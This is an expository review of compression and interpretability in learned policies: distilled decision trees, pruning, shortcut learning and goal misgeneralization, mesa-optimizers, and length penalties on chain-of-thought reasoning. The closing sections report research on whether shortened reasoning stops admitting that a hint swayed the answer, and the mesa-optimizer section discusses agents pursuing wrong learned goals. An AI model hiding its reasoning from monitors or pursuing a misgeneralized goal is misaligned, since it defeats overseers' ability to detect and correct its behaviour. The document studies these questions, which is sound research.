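One monkey's network behaved much like this. The curves ruled out another theory, in which the monkey works out which option is probably the good one and so treats a failure with A like a success with B. The curves also bent where standard models have straight lines, so the monkey's rate of learning depended on how strong its preference already was.

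For a two-unit network, the plot becomes a map of arrows for each kind of trial. One map showed that after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the other option, whereas standard theories of forgetting predict a drift to zero. Ji-An and colleagues tested this reading by adding the drift to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

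Larger networks need statistical summaries because no single plot can show everything. Networks with 5 to 20 units best predicted human choices in more complicated tasks. Ji-An and colleagues note that still more complex behaviour may need other types of network, such as disentangled recurrent networks, whose training encourages each unit to hold a separate quantity.

A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a standard psychological model. Its formula is fairly long, but it is readable because few of its values change over time.

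These networks learned to imitate choices, not to earn rewards. In the animal tasks, the small networks predicted choices at least as well as larger ones. However, limiting a network that learns the task itself can change its strategy. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* reports that networks without limits found an optimal strategy unlike people's, while a processing bottleneck made them more likely to solve the problem in stages.

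The same plots can also help interpret agents that learn from reward. Ji-An and colleagues trained a recurrent network to maximise reward in a related two-step task. Earlier researchers had concluded from such an agent's choices that it planned ahead using a model of the task, but the network's curves looked much more like those of an agent that infers which option is currently good.

### Turning a network into a program

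Another approach is to train a large network and then copy its behaviour into something simpler, which is called distillation. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, do it as follows:

1. Run the trained network, called the teacher, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state, with a limit on the number of leaves.
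3. Let the tree control the agent, and record what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that earns the most reward, rewrite it as "if" and "else" statements in Python, and merge branches that lead to the same action.

The third step matters because the tree makes mistakes that lead to states the teacher never visits. A tree trained only on the teacher's states has no examples of how to recover.

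Each question in the tree can concern one quantity or the difference between two, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. Using differences can make a tree much shorter. If the door agent's symbols are numbered from 1 to 10, the matching rule shrinks from nineteen questions to two: whether the key's number minus the left door's number is above −0.5, and whether it is below 0.5. On the Atari games, no tree without differences performed nearly as well as its teacher.

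Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. They failed on Tennis and on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops.

A person can also repair a program directly. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's position, the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found in ordinary networks. Kohler and colleagues edited the test to use the ball's position instead. Without retraining, the agent then kept its score even when the opponent stopped moving after each shot. In Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward came from shooting enemies. One added line made the submarine surface once it had collected a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

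### Running time and file size as stand-ins

Tests with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use measures a computer can calculate instead. In their 2025 evaluation of roughly 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision. They used its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

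The two measures rank trees differently. A tree is quick to run because each decision follows only one path through it, but a large tree takes up more space than some small networks with a similar number of parameters. This supports Lipton's objection that a deep tree can be harder to understand as a whole than a compact network. A small network offered the best balance of reward and simplicity in Lunar Lander, while a tree did in Pong. In Seaquest, where the state is 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the score that counted as solving the game.

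Kohler and colleagues point out that their running times agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. That is reassuring about the broad ranking, but a computer's effort can differ a lot from a person's. They print a program for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

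| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Coast | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 |

This program is tiny and runs almost instantly, but few people could say what it does by looking at it. Subtracting one score from another shows that pushing right scores higher than pushing left when v is above about 0.044p + 0.013. Near the bottom of the valley, where p is about −0.5, the car therefore pushes right unless it is already rolling left at more than about 0.009 (its top speed is 0.07). It mostly pushes in the direction it is moving, which is an easy rule to understand once the reader has done the algebra to find it.

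### How small can a tree get?

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, pruned distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method counts how often the policy uses each part of the tree and removes the least-used parts. It then runs the policy again and undoes any cut that lowers the reward too much.

In most tasks, pruning the tree reduced the reward slowly at first and then sharply. The tree for balancing a pole on a cart shrank to six leaves without losing any reward. Pruning occasionally raised the reward, perhaps by removing branches that had fitted noise in the data. In one version of Lunar Lander, for example, the tree earned 90 percent of the teacher's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52 percent with 116 and 78 percent with 32, though the scores varied widely between attempts.

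Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely used branches were essential, so they check the reward after each cut. But this check protects only branches that affect the reward in the simulated runs. A branch for an emergency that never came up in those runs would be cut.

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that an optimal policy for a maze can be a shallow decision tree. For a maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, some optimal policy is a tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), so each decision takes at most a constant multiple of log k + 2^d questions.

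In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds lines through the goal. The lines form a grid, and an agent can always take a shortest route by going to a corner of its current cell and then from corner to corner. The tree finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the possibilities. It then compares the cell's four corners by adding the agent's distance to each corner and that corner's known distance to the goal.

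With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the cell takes about 16 questions, and choosing a corner takes a few more. But the grid has up to about 40,000 cells, and the tree needs a separate branch for each one. The whole tree is therefore impractical to read, even though each decision is easy to follow. Kohler and colleagues similarly question how anyone can know that such trees are interpretable. The 2^d term also grows quickly, from 4 in two dimensions to 1,024 in ten. Mansour and colleagues give a procedure for building the tree from a map of the maze, so their result doesn't show that a learning agent would find it.

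### What the tree asks about

A decision tree is only as readable as its inputs. A rule such as "if pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.4, go left" is short, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. The Atari trees avoid this problem because a separate tool reads the positions of objects from the game's memory. In other settings, someone has to train a network to find the objects, and a reader can't detect that network's mistakes by inspecting the tree.

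The choice of inputs also limits what the policy can do. Kohler and colleagues note that an agent in Seaquest can't respond to its oxygen level if nobody included it among the inputs.

A compact program can be stranger and harder to understand than the rule it copies, even when its inputs are meaningful. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator. The expert applied 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after sowing, 35 units after 45 days and 54 units after 80 days. The distilled program gave exactly the same amounts using only five tests, and an agricultural expert confirmed that it relied on sensible factors. However, one test checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts the weight of the plants from the nitrogen.

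### When the copy differs from the teacher

Distillation can also lose part of the teacher's behaviour. Even before pruning, Ringer and Tokic's tree for the running robot scored 5,023, while its teacher scored 8,898. The tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 and its teacher 3,917. In one version of Lunar Lander the tree scored higher than its teacher, 233 against 149, so there too the two behaved differently.

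If engineers replace the network with the tree, this matters only for performance. If they keep the network and use the tree to explain it, a reader may mispredict what the network will do, even when the two almost always agree. Suppose the door agent's network has learned the matching rule. In the training rooms, a one-leaf tree that always outputs "left" agrees with it 95 percent of the time. Someone who trusted the tree would wrongly expect the network to fail in a building where the matching doors are on the right.

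A tree can also leave out a shortcut that the teacher uses. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.9 percent correlated, so the teacher's recorded moves barely indicate which one it was following. A tree that used only the ball would have fitted those moves nearly as well, and a reader might have concluded that the teacher had no shortcut. To find out what the teacher relies on, researchers need to separate the two cues, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent.

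### A readable memory for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually receives a full record of everything it has seen and done, which gets longer at every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the record with a short summary that a Python program keeps up to date:

$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1})$$

The program φ takes the previous summary, the latest observation and the last action, and returns a new summary. The agent receives only its instructions and this summary. A second copy of the language model writes and revises candidate programs. The search accepts a program if the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as it does with the full record, and favours programs that produce shorter summaries.

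For household tasks such as putting an object in a given place, the program keeps a summary of where the agent is, what it is holding, where it has already looked and what stage it has reached. The agent's average input fell from 281 to 82 tokens per step, and its success rate fell from 100 to 96 percent. Across ten kinds of task and three runs, average success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the summaries, which was not a detectable difference (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). Chittepu and colleagues also hid groups of summary fields from the agent. Success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, so the agent was using most of what the programs recorded.

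The summary is an information bottleneck that people can read. It is all the agent retains of its past, so a fact that doesn't affect the summary can't affect later choices. But a large language model still chooses the actions, and the program doesn't show how.

The length of these programs is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Eight of the ten have between 165 and 428 lines. The other two have 10 and 18 lines and just keep the last 40 steps. They are the easiest to understand, but they reveal the least about what the agent needs to remember, and they shortened its input little or not at all.

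### A compact method that people would not expect

A compact solution can be unfamiliar to people. Nanda and colleagues trained a network with weight decay to add modulo 113, and it learned a method based on trigonometry. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

It treats each number as an angle on a dial with 113 positions. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next turns the dial by k positions, so the number a has the angle 2πka/113. The network represents the sine and cosine of the angles for both inputs, a and b. It then combines them using the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as

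$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

This gives the angle for a + b. Leaving aside the weight on each frequency, every possible answer c then gets the score

$$\sum_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

In addition modulo 113, the right answer to 100 + 50 is 37. With c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency and each cosine is 1. The network in the paper's main example used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so the cosines for 37 add up to 5. For the neighbouring answer, 38, they add up to about −2. A single low frequency would barely separate the two answers, since the cosine for 38 at frequency 1 is 0.998.

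The formula is short, but the researchers couldn't see it in the addition network's weights until they broke the network's activity down into frequencies. Someone who knows only that the network is accurate can already predict its answers, so the formula is useful for predicting the effect of a change, such as removing one of the frequencies.

Weight decay favours methods that a network can carry out with small weights. Multiplying sines and cosines is evidently such a method for this network, though most people would find subtracting 113 far easier.

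## When is the cheapest policy a shortcut?

Compression penalizes a policy for the resources it uses, so a shortcut scores higher overall whenever it reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. This depends on how reliable the misleading cue is and which resource the designer penalizes.

### A worked example with three bits

Suppose an agent sees three bits. The first two are random, and the right action is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The third bit, the cue, equals the right action 95 percent of the time. The right action earns 1 point.

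The agent needs both of the first two bits to compute the XOR, because either one alone gives no information about the answer. The designer could deduct λ points for each input bit that the agent copies into the part of the network that chooses actions. Alternatively, the agent could compute the XOR first and lose points only for passing on the result.

| Policy | Average score, paying for copied inputs | Average score, computing before the charge |
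|---|---|---|
| XOR rule | 1 − 2λ | 1 − λ |
| Follow the cue | 0.95 − λ | 0.95 − λ |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the penalty λ applies to the inputs the agent copies, the XOR rule is the best policy when λ is below 0.05, the cue is best between 0.05 and 0.45, and guessing is best above 0.45. At λ = 0.2, for example, the rule scores 0.6 and the cue scores 0.75. If the agent can compute the XOR before the penalty applies, the rule scores 0.8 at λ = 0.2 and beats the cue at every value of λ.

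An information bottleneck can favour the shortcut or let the agent avoid it, depending on what it penalizes. A mask that passes or blocks whole sentences penalizes copied inputs, which favours the cue. A bottleneck placed after a large encoder penalizes only the encoder's output, so the agent can avoid the shortcut if training finds an encoder that computes the XOR. A penalty on the size of the whole program would count the XOR wherever the agent computed it, and would favour the cue again.

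Whether following the cue is the best policy also depends on how reliable the cue is. If the cue agrees with the right action a fraction q of the time, following it is best when the penalty per copied input is between 1 − q and q − 0.5. No penalty falls in that range when q is 0.75 or less. When q is 0.99, the range is 0.01 to 0.49.

The door agent's shortcut is harder to avoid because "go left" doesn't depend on any input. Under a penalty on policy complexity, the matching rule scores 1 − 0.29λ per training room, while "go left" scores 0.95 for any λ. The shortcut therefore scores higher once λ passes about 0.17, even if the agent computes the answer before the penalty applies. In the XOR example, the rule and the cue both produce actions that carry one bit, so a penalty on policy complexity doesn't favour the cue.

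### Simple rules come first

Networks tend to learn simple rules first even when nobody charges them for complexity. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and people have it too.

In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The eight kinds of bee differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but misclassified some bees. Both people and small neural networks learned the bees that fitted such a rule before the exceptions.

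The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, the number of features that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks. In the three-bit example, always choosing the same action has a sensitivity of 0, following the cue has 1 and the XOR rule has 2. A learner that moves from low to high sensitivity will reach the shortcut before the XOR rule.

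Early rules can also persist. When twenty people who had mastered one version of the task then saw bees with one feature hidden, they tended to rely on whichever feature they had favoured while learning. This was reasonable, since the full rule may give no answer when a feature is missing, but a person who had started by relying on a misleading cue could fall back on it in the same way.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will move from a simple cue to a more complex rule. In their theory, a learner chooses the model p with the smallest value of

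$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to record each right answer because the model predicts it imperfectly. As N increases, L(p) stays fixed, but the total number of extra bits, N × D(p), grows.

In the XOR example, relying on the cue adds about 0.29 bits per example to the total description. If the XOR rule takes 40 more bits to describe than the cue, it gives the shorter total after about 140 examples, or about 500 if the cue is right 99 percent of the time. If the cue is never wrong in training, no amount of data will make the rule's total shorter. Doubling the weight on each bit of the model has the same effect on the choice as halving the number of examples, so stronger compression and less data both favor the cue.

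Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to say whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable guide to the answer. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another set, each picture carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks helped predict the answer, but the network had to memorise each pattern separately. Networks used the shape with a moderate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks as the data increased.

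The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The networks were image classifiers, not agents. Description length was estimated from how quickly a network learned to use a feature, so "simple" here means easy for a network to learn, which isn't the same as easy for a person to interpret.

The watermark result suggests that limiting complexity can keep a network from using a complicated misleading cue, just as Igl and colleagues' bottleneck kept theirs from using one. The colour result shows the opposite effect when the misleading cue is simple.

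Large networks may also keep a shortcut by memorising the training examples in which the cue fails instead of learning the intended features, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains. A door agent could go left in most rooms and remember each exception. Compression makes that list harder to keep. If there are many exceptions, the matching rule takes less capacity to store than the list, but if there are few, the agent may just ignore them.

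### Shortcuts in game-playing agents

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin, like those Langosco and colleagues trained, still picks up many coins by accident because they lie on its route to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

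Langosco and colleagues found a different kind of ambiguity when they trained an agent in a maze where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. It had learned to follow colour more than shape, although both had predicted the reward perfectly during training.

When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle in Pong, networks that had learned to follow it fell to the scores of random play. The ball flickers in the game, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

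Compression doesn't seem to have caused either shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and varied the position of the coin, not the agent's capacity. In Pong, ordinary deep networks learned the same shortcut as agents that used named concepts and a decision tree. A simpler explanation is that the cues were almost perfectly reliable in training. When a cue is never wrong in training, an agent loses no reward by following it, so even a slight preference for simplicity is enough for the agent to learn the shortcut. If the paddle is easier to track than a flickering ball, following the paddle could earn more reward, and the agent could learn the shortcut even without that preference.

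Some of the same researchers then looked for shortcuts in many more Atari games by making simplified versions of them (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and the simplified version stops all the cars. About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then tried a modified version.

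People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 modified games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Deep agents usually did much worse on the modified games than on the originals. Even IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that used named concepts and decision trees lost less than 30 percent on nine games.

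The researchers conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results rule out the explanation that most of the new games were harder, but an agent can also fail because a screen looks unfamiliar, without having relied on any particular cue. The Pong result is stronger evidence because the researchers identified the cue and removed it. They chose the 15 modifications partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail on simplified games in general.

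The tests also don't show that smaller policies are safer. The decision-tree agents received the positions and other properties of objects, which protected them from changes in colour. IMPALA, which had a more elaborate network than the other deep agents, held up better than they did.

### What pruning removes

In the examples so far, a rule and its shortcut differ only in rare cases, and pruning a network seems to hurt its performance most on unusual cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually removed weights from image classifiers during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. The results below are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

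| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly compared with the network's overall accuracy. At the researchers' significance level, about 50 classes would count as affected by chance, so the result for 30 percent pruning is weak. The result for 50 percent pruning is much clearer, even though average accuracy fell by less than one point. Some affected classes improved, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

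Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that pruned and unpruned networks usually classified differently. With 90 percent of the weights removed, these made up about a tenth of the test images. They were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40 percent of them correctly. People who examined a sample said that 44 percent required a fine distinction between similar classes and that 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate official label. For other images, both figures were 9 percent. Some of what pruning removed may therefore have been memorised labelling errors, and losing those does little harm.

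Pruning could turn an agent's rule into a shortcut without much effect on its average score. If the door agent stopped handling the few training rooms where the right-hand door matches, its policy would become "go left". Hooker and colleagues' results show that average accuracy can hide this kind of selective loss, though they didn't test whether their networks had switched to shortcuts.

The size of the loss depends on the compression method. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, affected 119 classes in its most aggressive form, far fewer than heavy pruning did. The loss may also depend on the network's spare capacity. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of images with ten classes, pruning half the weights significantly affected only one class. The effect on a large modern model could be smaller for the same reason, but these experiments aren't enough to show that.

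### Compressible networks that resist shortcuts

A network can be easy to compress without relying on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. Networks trained with large learning rates relied less on misleading cues and kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed neurons.

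One of their tests closely resembles the XOR example. The right answer depended on whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, which is XOR extended to more than two bits. Whether a shorter string contained an odd number of ones gave a simpler cue, which matched the right answer in 90 percent of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Networks trained with large learning rates did better on the test and were also easier to prune. The researchers found the same pattern with coloured digits and with photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds.

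The paper attributes the effect partly to confident mistakes. A network that follows the cue gets the exceptions wrong, and large learning rates make it more confident in those wrong answers. Under the usual training loss, giving the right answer a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the loss, while giving it 0.4 adds only 1.3. A few very confident mistakes can therefore push the network away from the cue.

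This is good evidence that compressible networks don't have to rely on shortcuts, at least for classifiers. But Barsbey and colleagues got compressible networks by changing the size of the training steps rather than by penalizing information or connections, so their results don't show that compression pressure itself makes a network more robust. The mechanism they describe also requires some exceptions in the training data.

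### Does varied training help?

Varied training data can make the cue less reliable, but only if it sometimes separates the cue from the goal. CoinRun generates each level at random, so the walls, enemies and obstacles vary. Langosco and colleagues found that agents still learned the shortcut when the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

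In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three simple grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. The agents kept pursuing the wrong goal, reaching the corner, until it conflicted with the right one in about 10 percent of training levels. A second task, about keys and chests, also needed about 10 percent, and the third only about 1 percent.

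They prove that a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the levels that expose it are rare enough. Training that only guarantees a policy within 0.05 of the best, for example, may produce "go left".

One remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the best possible reward. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the method selects more of those levels. This reduced the share of them needed in the original data from about 10 percent to 1 percent or less.

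The same method would help in the XOR example. Once the cue fails in a quarter of the training cases, the policy that follows it is never the best of the three, no matter how much weight compression gets. But the method needs levels where the two goals conflict, a correct reward in those levels, and a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the keys-and-chests task, one version with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

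Variety may also affect how easily people can interpret an agent. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels. Two researchers judged whether eight features in each network were interpretable, mainly by checking whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object. The numbers in the table are averages over two training runs, and those in the last column are also averaged over both researchers.

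| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When trained on 100 levels, the network seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level took. A network trained on many levels had features for coins, enemies and obstacles. When the researchers used these features to make the network ignore buzzsaws, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed.

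The interpretability scores were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that variety produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

Even if the hypothesis is right, recognisable features don't reveal the agent's goal. The coin was at the end of these levels too, so an agent could have a clear coin detector and still run right when the coin was elsewhere. At one point the network briefly misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimate of success rose from 95 to 98 percent. This is consistent with a learned association between coins and walls, but one mistake is far too little evidence to establish it.

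### Could the shortest policy be a search?

The shortcuts so far are simple reactions to a cue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a more complicated possibility, that training produces a policy that itself searches for actions that achieve some goal. The paper calls such a policy a mesa-optimizer.

They argue that this is more plausible if training is a search for the shortest program that solves a task. For example, an agent might have to go from any square of an 11 by 11 grid to any other. A table of the right move for every start and goal needs 14,520 entries (121 × 120), while a program that searches for the shortest route needs only a few lines and a description of the goal. If the walls can also move, the table quickly becomes enormous, but the search program stays the same length.

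Such a program could be short and still make the agent hard to predict, because a reader may have to run the search to find out what the agent will do. The goal could also be hard to identify, especially if a neural network stores it across many weights. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" would produce the same plans in ordinary CoinRun levels. They may also take about the same number of bits to describe, in which case compression gives no reason to choose one over the other. If the wall takes fewer bits to describe, compression favours the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one, because it uses its abilities to pursue that goal.

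Two of the objections come from Hubinger and colleagues themselves. Real training doesn't look for the shortest program, and it usually makes small changes to the weights, so it may never find a search procedure even if one would be shorter than the current policy. They therefore say it is less clear how far realistic training favours mesa-optimizers.

Their other objection is that searching takes many steps, so a penalty on running time favors policies that store useful rules worked out during training. Limits on program length and running time can therefore have opposite effects. The bracket circuit in the sparse language model is a small example of a stored rule, because it uses an average instead of counting the brackets.

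A policy's length also depends on the language it is written in. A loop takes one line in Python, but a network that passes information through its layers only once needs separate neurons for every step of the loop. Search may therefore be a long program for such a network. This matters less for recurrent networks, which can reuse the same neurons.

The game-playing agents described above don't provide much evidence of learned search either. A tendency to run right and avoid obstacles would explain most of what the CoinRun agents did. Behaviour that looks like planning can also come from something simpler, as Ji-An and colleagues' plots of a small network suggested.

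## What happens when a language model is trained to reason in fewer words?

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is a partial record of how the model's policy produces the answer, written in ordinary language that people can read without first decoding neurons or weights. Developers often train models to shorten it because each token takes time and money to generate.

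In experiments, the shorter reasoning has sometimes been as clear as the longer version and sometimes left out things a reader would need to know. There is little evidence that length penalties produce reasoning that people can't read but that still helps the model solve problems.

### Why the text is partly readable

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Later steps can therefore use an intermediate result, such as the first sum in a long calculation. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so it favours chains of thought that help the model reach it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect chains of thought to reveal something about how the model decides.

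However, much of the computation takes place inside the network and doesn't have to appear in the text. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible argument for it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, therefore measures monitorability rather than whether the text is faithful to the whole computation. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect one particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test.

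Some of the text a model writes while reasoning is unnecessary. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, started with a model that wrote more than a page to work out 1 + 1. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length of reasoning.

### A length penalty in full

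Arora and Zanette's penalty gives each response the reward

$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts each problem several times, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of its correct attempts. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

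Suppose the correct attempts at a problem average 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 400, and α is 0.4.

| Attempt | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 1,400 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Correct, 1,800 tokens | 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

With this α, a correct answer always earns more than 0.6, so the model never gains by giving a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one. The formula compares attempts only at the same problem, so it doesn't penalise answers to hard problems for needing more text. But it favours shorter answers however short the average already is, so once the average falls to 500 tokens, a 600-token answer counts as long.

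Arora and Zanette prove that in an idealised setting, where the model can learn any response, the best policy gives the shortest correct response to every prompt. That response doesn't have to explain anything. Guan and colleagues expect a length penalty, in principle, to teach a model to leave out whatever it doesn't need for the answer. For example, the model could stop admitting that a hint influenced it.

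Many training programs divide the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, which can make the penalty much harsher than intended. If every attempt at a problem is correct, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, so the division cancels α and even a mild penalty has a strong effect. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

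Without it, an α of 0.1 cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on a standard set of math problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, with a 2.2 percent loss of accuracy. An α of 0.2 shortened the reasoning by 83 percent on school-level problems but by only 27 percent on competition problems. The model also checked its work less as its reasoning got shorter. At an α of 0.4, it backtracked an average of 6 times per problem instead of 19, and verified its work about once instead of nearly five times.

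Developers use many variations of the length penalty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes some that are more lenient on long responses and others that adjust to the model's current accuracy.

### The hint test

In 2026, two researchers in the MATS fellowship programme tested the same kind of penalty for side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems. They also examined versions of a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that Arora and Zanette had already trained. The strongest compression cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15 percent of its original length.

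The main test used 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, the hint had probably influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning cited the hint as a reason for the answer.

The share of switched answers whose reasoning contained an admission rose with the strength of the penalty in all three models. It also rose in proportion to how much the model's reasoning had shortened on a separate set of mathematics problems. If the penalty mainly removed admissions, this share would be expected to fall.

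One possible explanation is that answers of certain lengths are more likely to acknowledge the hint, and training produced more of them. To test this, the researchers applied the original Qwen3-4B's rate of acknowledgement at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths. At the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59 percent of the rise unexplained. The trained model acknowledged the hint more often than the original did even in answers of the same length, and the researchers could not find out why.

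They also showed the models a finished chain of thought and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They phrased the question both positively and negatively so that a general tendency to say "yes" would not affect the result. The trained model was more likely than the original to answer that the hint had been significant, even when both read exactly the same text.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

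Arora and Zanette had run almost the same test on their own models and found that faithfulness fell.

| Model | Share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|
| Before the length penalty | 62% |
| Trained with α = 0.05 | 58% |
| Trained with α = 0.1 | 48% |
| Trained with α = 0.2 | 52% |
| Trained with α = 0.4 | 52% |
| A comparable model not trained to reason at length | 30% |

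These figures come from a program that searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "Professor". Suppose the reasoning includes the professor's opinion and a statement that it will be ignored, but still arrives at D. The search counts this as faithful because the hint appears in the text, whereas the MATS researchers' judge counts it as unfaithful because the text denies the hint's influence.

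The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, among 100 switched answers, the number that mention the hint could fall from 60 to 50 after training, while the number that give it as a reason rises from 20 to 30.

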